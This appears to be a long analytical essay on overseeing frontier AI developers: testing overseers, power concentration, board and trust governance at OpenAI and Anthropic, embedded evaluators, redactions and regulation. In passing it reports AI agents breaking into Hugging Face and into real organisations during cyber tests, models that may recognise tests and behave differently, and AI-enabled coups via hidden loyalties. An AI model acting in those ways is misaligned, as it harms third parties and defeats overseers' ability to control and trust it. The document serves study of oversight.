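| Seeded tests run by outsiders | Strong evidence | Some, for flaws the testers can build | Very little |
| Random back-checks | Strong evidence | Some, if there is a reliable answer to compare with | Some against repeated lies, little against one |
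| Reports from protected informants | Some | Little | Some, if a colleague knows about the misconduct |
| Independent pay, random assignment and rotation | None directly | None directly | None directly, but less reason to be disloyal |

Attention is the easiest quality to verify because a developer can plant many simple tests. Competence is harder to verify because someone has to create a realistic flaw and know that it is one. A developer whose system knows more than its staff might reuse, as tests, old answers that later proved wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on AI output. But an overseer who is aware of the bias can still accept a wrong answer, and a planted test can catch that.

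Competence also fades when AI takes over the work that kept people in practice, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026). A developer should therefore repeat its competence tests. Hard tests with prompt feedback would probably also help committee members stay in practice.

Loyalty is the hardest quality to verify in an overseer, because a single lie could release a dangerous answer, and outsiders who reread 20% of transcripts would probably miss the lie.

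Police forces have tested loyalty more directly. Rahman cited internal investigators who dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether they would hand them in. In New York, some honest officers joined corrupt groups as informants, and their colleagues could no longer be sure whom to trust. A developer could similarly stage improper offers to its committee members. Unlike seeded transcripts, this would make a member who received a real offer wonder whether it was a test. But a small test offer reveals little about how someone would respond to a much larger one, and members who expect such tests may become suspicious of honest colleagues.

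Personnel screening adds some evidence about loyalty before an appointment, but the developer would still have to decide who keeps the test schedule, controls the pay fund and receives the informants' reports after it. In the model case, the board would probably do these jobs or choose who does. It may prefer committees with clean records, and it could get them by making the tests easy.

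## Who oversees the developer at the top of the chain

In the model case, the board at the top has the final say on safety. It reports only to the developer's owners, who have the most to gain from running the system because they make money when it gives useful answers.

A board could neglect its duties or use the system for its own purposes, and the two committees would struggle to stop that misuse because the board can dismiss them.

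### How restricted access concentrates power

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in their 2012 paper on Oracle AI that even a well-behaved question-answering system would give great power to the first group that had one. That group would choose the questions and could act on the answers before anyone else knew them. They proposed publishing questions in advance and requiring nine-tenths approval.

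Publishing the questions would let outsiders object before anyone could act on an answer. This might suit a question about a disease, but in the model case, where the AI is asked to find a software flaw, it would show attackers where to look before the engineers had fixed the flaw. The developer could show such questions to a regulator instead. A nine-tenths voting rule requires unanimity in a body with fewer than ten members, and in a body of 100 it lets any 11 members block a question. But a board that chose all 100 members could probably find 90 who agreed with it.

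*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group might use AI to take over a country. Anyone who seized power in the past needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and some of them could refuse. AI systems that did this work would remove that check. Leaders might build an AI workforce loyal to them personally, or hide such a loyalty in systems that other people rely on. They might also have exclusive access to capabilities that help in seizing power, such as planning or cyberattacks. Restricting access to an AI system makes such exclusive access more likely.

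Secrecy also leaves fewer people able to report a leader who misuses the system. Suppose each person who sees the misuse has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 200 employees can see it, someone will almost certainly report it. The chance falls to about 72% if only a dozen can see it, and to about 27% if only three can. The real chances would be lower if the leader had chosen those people for their loyalty.

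The model case limits some misuse by humans. An interlocutor who types questions in supervised sessions can't direct thousands of copies of the system at once, and one who gets only yes-or-no answers would need a very long time to extract a detailed plan. The danger is greater at a company that restricts its best system to its own staff but lets it work throughout the business.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, examined this practice, which they called internal deployment. Most of them worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers. They expected the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that built them, and some never to be released. A company whose AI can automate AI research has a reason to keep it from competitors, and each improvement could help the company pull further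 ahead. If outsiders didn't know how capable the system was, the company could gain economic and political power unnoticed.

Stix and colleagues acknowledged that little is publicly known about how companies use AI internally, so their argument is about what could happen. They recommended that each company create a board to oversee internal deployment and a team to supervise it day to day, and grant access to the system based on need. If the company appointed both bodies, they would have the same weakness as the committees in the model case. But they also proposed giving government agencies information about the systems' capabilities and safeguards, so somebody outside the company would know what it had.

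Releasing a model brings some scrutiny. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies often improve a public product when its problems become visible, whereas internal use creates no such pressure. Most legal duties also begin only when a company releases a system externally.

### Why wider access is not a simple remedy

Giving more people access would make the power less exclusive, but more people could then misuse the system. In September 2026 OpenAI classed its GPT-6 Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its own safety framework. It limited the model's strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

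If a million people could use those functions, and one in 100,000 wanted to carry out a serious attack, there would be ten attackers. Defenders would have the same tools, but they would need time to fix every weakness, while an attacker needs to find only one. The restriction keeps the functions from almost all of these people, but it doesn't restrict OpenAI, which decides who joins the small group.

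A developer can partly escape this dilemma by separating the power to use a system from the power to see how others use it. If ten outside observers could read the session logs but couldn't type to the system, the board would find it harder to hide misuse, and the system wouldn't gain ten more users. The observers would still have to read what the system writes and could leak it, so the developer would need to choose them carefully and shouldn't do so alone.

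Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also wanted several independent parties to have access to powerful capabilities, so that none had them exclusively. That would work best for capabilities that help people defend themselves or check one another, because sharing the means of attack among five organisations could make all five able to attack.

### The OpenAI board that lost

Before November 2023, OpenAI's board seemed a good way to keep financial interests out of the top tier of oversight. It was the board of a non-profit that controlled the company. Its independent members held no shares, and the directors had a duty to the mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors.

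On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The board had the formal power to dismiss Altman but lacked the support to keep him out. It never explained its decision well enough to persuade the staff, many of whom were hoping to sell shares in a deal that the crisis put at risk. It had also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

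An outside law firm reviewed the dismissal and concluded in 2024 that it came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety. The episode therefore doesn't show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous system. But staff and investors might resist that too, since stopping a valuable system would also cost them money. In the model case, if the board dismissed a popular head of research, the interlocutor and both committees could leave as well.

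OpenAI has since formalised its safety oversight. In May 2024 it created a Safety and Security Committee, which at first included Altman. He left that September, when the committee became independent of management under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee receives briefings on the safety tests of major models and can delay their release. When OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the committee stayed with the non-profit foundation, which appoints the corporation's directors. Kolter sat on the foundation's board but not the corporation's, although most of the other directors sat on both.

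Kolter has declined to say whether the committee has ever used its power to delay a release, so outsiders can't judge how strict the committee is. The power also applies late in development, when a model is about to be released. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that this incident happened much earlier in development than the tests that usually precede a release.

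### Anthropic's trust and its changing rule

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, gives people with no financial stake in the company a say in choosing its directors. The trust has places for five trustees. Special stock gives them the right to elect and remove some of the directors, and Anthropic designed this right to grow in stages until it covered a majority of the board. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors.

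The trustees receive advance notice of certain major decisions, but they can't stop a training run or hold back a model themselves. They would have to replace directors and rely on the new ones to act, which would probably be too slow in an emergency. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This protects the company against trustees who behave badly, but it leaves the Trust subject to the shareholders. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing to go public, which would add shareholders who had no part in this arrangement.

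In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling the risks of more capable models. It dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued.

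That argument may well be right, but the pledge was supposed to hold when stopping would hurt the company, and having close competitors is one reason it would. Under an earlier version of the policy, the board approved changes after consulting the Trust, so nobody outside Anthropic's own structure had to agree. An interlocutor who could rewrite the list of approved questions whenever it became inconvenient would be in a similar position.

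Developers need to revise their rules as they learn more, and Anthropic made this change openly. The new policy also relies on published risk reports, which outsiders can criticise. To bind itself more firmly, a developer could require six months' notice before weakening a rule, so that it couldn't drop the rule in the week it first mattered. It could also require an outside body's consent.

An outside review shows how much depends on who interprets the rules. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that assesses the most advanced AI models, examined part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

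In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the view of METR's Ajeya Cotra that Anthropic seemed to have passed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy. So outsiders can publicly dispute Anthropic's reading of its rules, but Anthropic still decides whether it has crossed a threshold and what to do about it.

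### Evaluators inside the building

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with much the same access as an employee. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research argued that this misses the serious harm a model can do while the company is still using it internally. Testing the model alone also can't show how the company monitors it or responds to warning signs, both of which affect the risk. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

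Anthropic was quicker to act on its pledge. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that the team's six members had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the designs because evaluators may also work for other companies.

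OpenAI announced its arrangements with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a small trial that OpenAI had already run over the summer. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher, and they found several weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received.

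| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | From October 2026 | Four months, announced in November 2026 |
| People | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, with three kinds of material excluded | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour; staff whom OpenAI has approved |
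| Publication | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators couldn't disclose the redactions | No veto by Anthropic; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Public reports; Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

The terms have clearly improved since the summer, but several researchers thought OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so employees with concerns about the company would have to reveal themselves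 to it.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising access to source code, training data and monitoring systems where an assessment needs them. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the evaluators' right to explain their limits publicly as essential. OpenAI said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

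Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher, objecting that OpenAI often approves each member of an assessment team and can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, trade secrets or technical difficulty. The magazine isn't neutral, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but its account of the terms largely agrees with the public radio report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought highly of the chosen assessors and welcomed the voluntary programme, but concluded that it didn't meet the pledge.

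Anthropic's programme also has limits. It has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing part of a risk report, is in that tier. NDTV also cited a Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators published, because they feared losing trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, but details of how a company trains its models can be both trade secrets and important evidence of risk.

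Both companies choose their evaluators. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies supply access and tokens (free use of their models). This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator still needs the developer's permission to return. Anthropic compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners that financial regulators place inside large banks, and admitted that the comparison was imperfect. Banks can't choose their examiners, and a bank regulator can order changes.

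None of the embedded evaluators can stop a training run or a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. In the model case, an embedded evaluator would be most useful if it took over jobs that the board shouldn't do, such as keeping the schedule of seeded tests and selecting transcripts at random. The board could still ignore the evaluator's findings, but it would find it harder to keep them secret.

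### Reading a redacted report

The most substantial product of outside access so far is METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Using internal data and interviews with staff, METR's researchers estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The study began before the September pledges, and Anthropic describes it as separate from them.

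Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacted most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder for others to check. He defended them by arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

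Readers of the published assessment, like a second committee that sees only summaries, can't tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusions from the full evidence. METR acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. But readers know that something is missing, because METR listed the important kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. If the first committee had to mark every omission in its summaries, the second committee would similarly know which transcripts to request.

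Redactions haven't always been so heavy. In early 2026, METR studied the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, nothing important to its conclusions was redacted. The later study may have been redacted more heavily because it dealt more directly with how a company gets ahead of its competitors. If so, outsiders will find it hardest to check the evidence on the subject where, according to Stix and colleagues, secrecy does most to concentrate power.

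### What governments can require

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a board committee and outside auditors or evaluators. The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It has had some effect, since OpenAI presented its November programme as part of keeping this promise. But a company can apparently satisfy the Accord with evaluators it chose and terms it negotiated.

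Illinois has turned to legislation on outside audits of AI developers (SB 315), and California to legislation on the auditors (AB 1405). The version of AB 1405 that legislators considered in 2025 would require anyone auditing an AI system under a state law to enrol with a state agency, and would let the public report enrolled auditors for misconduct. This would give the auditors an overseer that the developer hadn't appointed, but enrolment alone wouldn't make them independent. In Gujarat, legally required audits of polluting plants achieved little while the plants could choose and pay their auditors.

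Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee, overrule and stop them. But the organisation using a system appoints the people who oversee it, so the article strengthens the lower tiers of a chain more than the top. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

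Article 92 lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, if the developer's documents aren't enough to show whether the developer is complying with the Act. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate serious risks across the EU. The Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Other articles let it fine a developer that refuses, or order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026.

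Article 92 of the EU AI Act comes closest of these outside checks to placing an overseer above the developer, because the developer doesn't choose the examiner and can't refuse access without risking a penalty. Its main weakness is that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer that restricted its most capable system to one interlocutor might therefore never have to give an examiner access.

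The size of this gap depends partly on what "deploy" means in law. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that the word could usually cover more than public release, and that some texts expressly included internal use. A regulator could use a broad reading to inspect a system that never leaves the company, but it would first have to learn that the system existed, and the company might challenge the reading in court.

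Courts can also oversee a developer, though usually only after harm has occurred. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general claimed that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reported. No court has yet established this. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that an embedded evaluator could only ask for.

### When the evaluation goes wrong

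An outside evaluator that tests a dangerous system is an interlocutor as well as an overseer. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, some of which Irregular, an outside evaluator, had run. The tests had been running since April, and a configuration mistake let the models reach real targets. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

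These tests were meant to find out how dangerous the models were, but they also gave the models an opportunity to do harm. A developer that brings in five evaluators may therefore need to secure five more test environments, each with its own staff and possible mistakes. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations for a time, which was sensible but meant outsiders were learning less about its models. A second evaluator could check each configuration before a test begins. This would be easier than judging the results, because engineers can determine which networks a test environment can reach.

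Evaluators also hold secrets that other people want. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public AI models, and in May they probed its systems. METR believed they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. An initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside them. METR deserves credit for checking and publishing the result, but outside evaluation is meant to avoid relying on organisations to check themselves.

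Even a careful evaluator can run short of time. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong or overconfident, or left out important details. The team disclosed this, so readers can discount its findings accordingly. A developer or a second evaluator could measure these errors and omissions directly with seeded tests.
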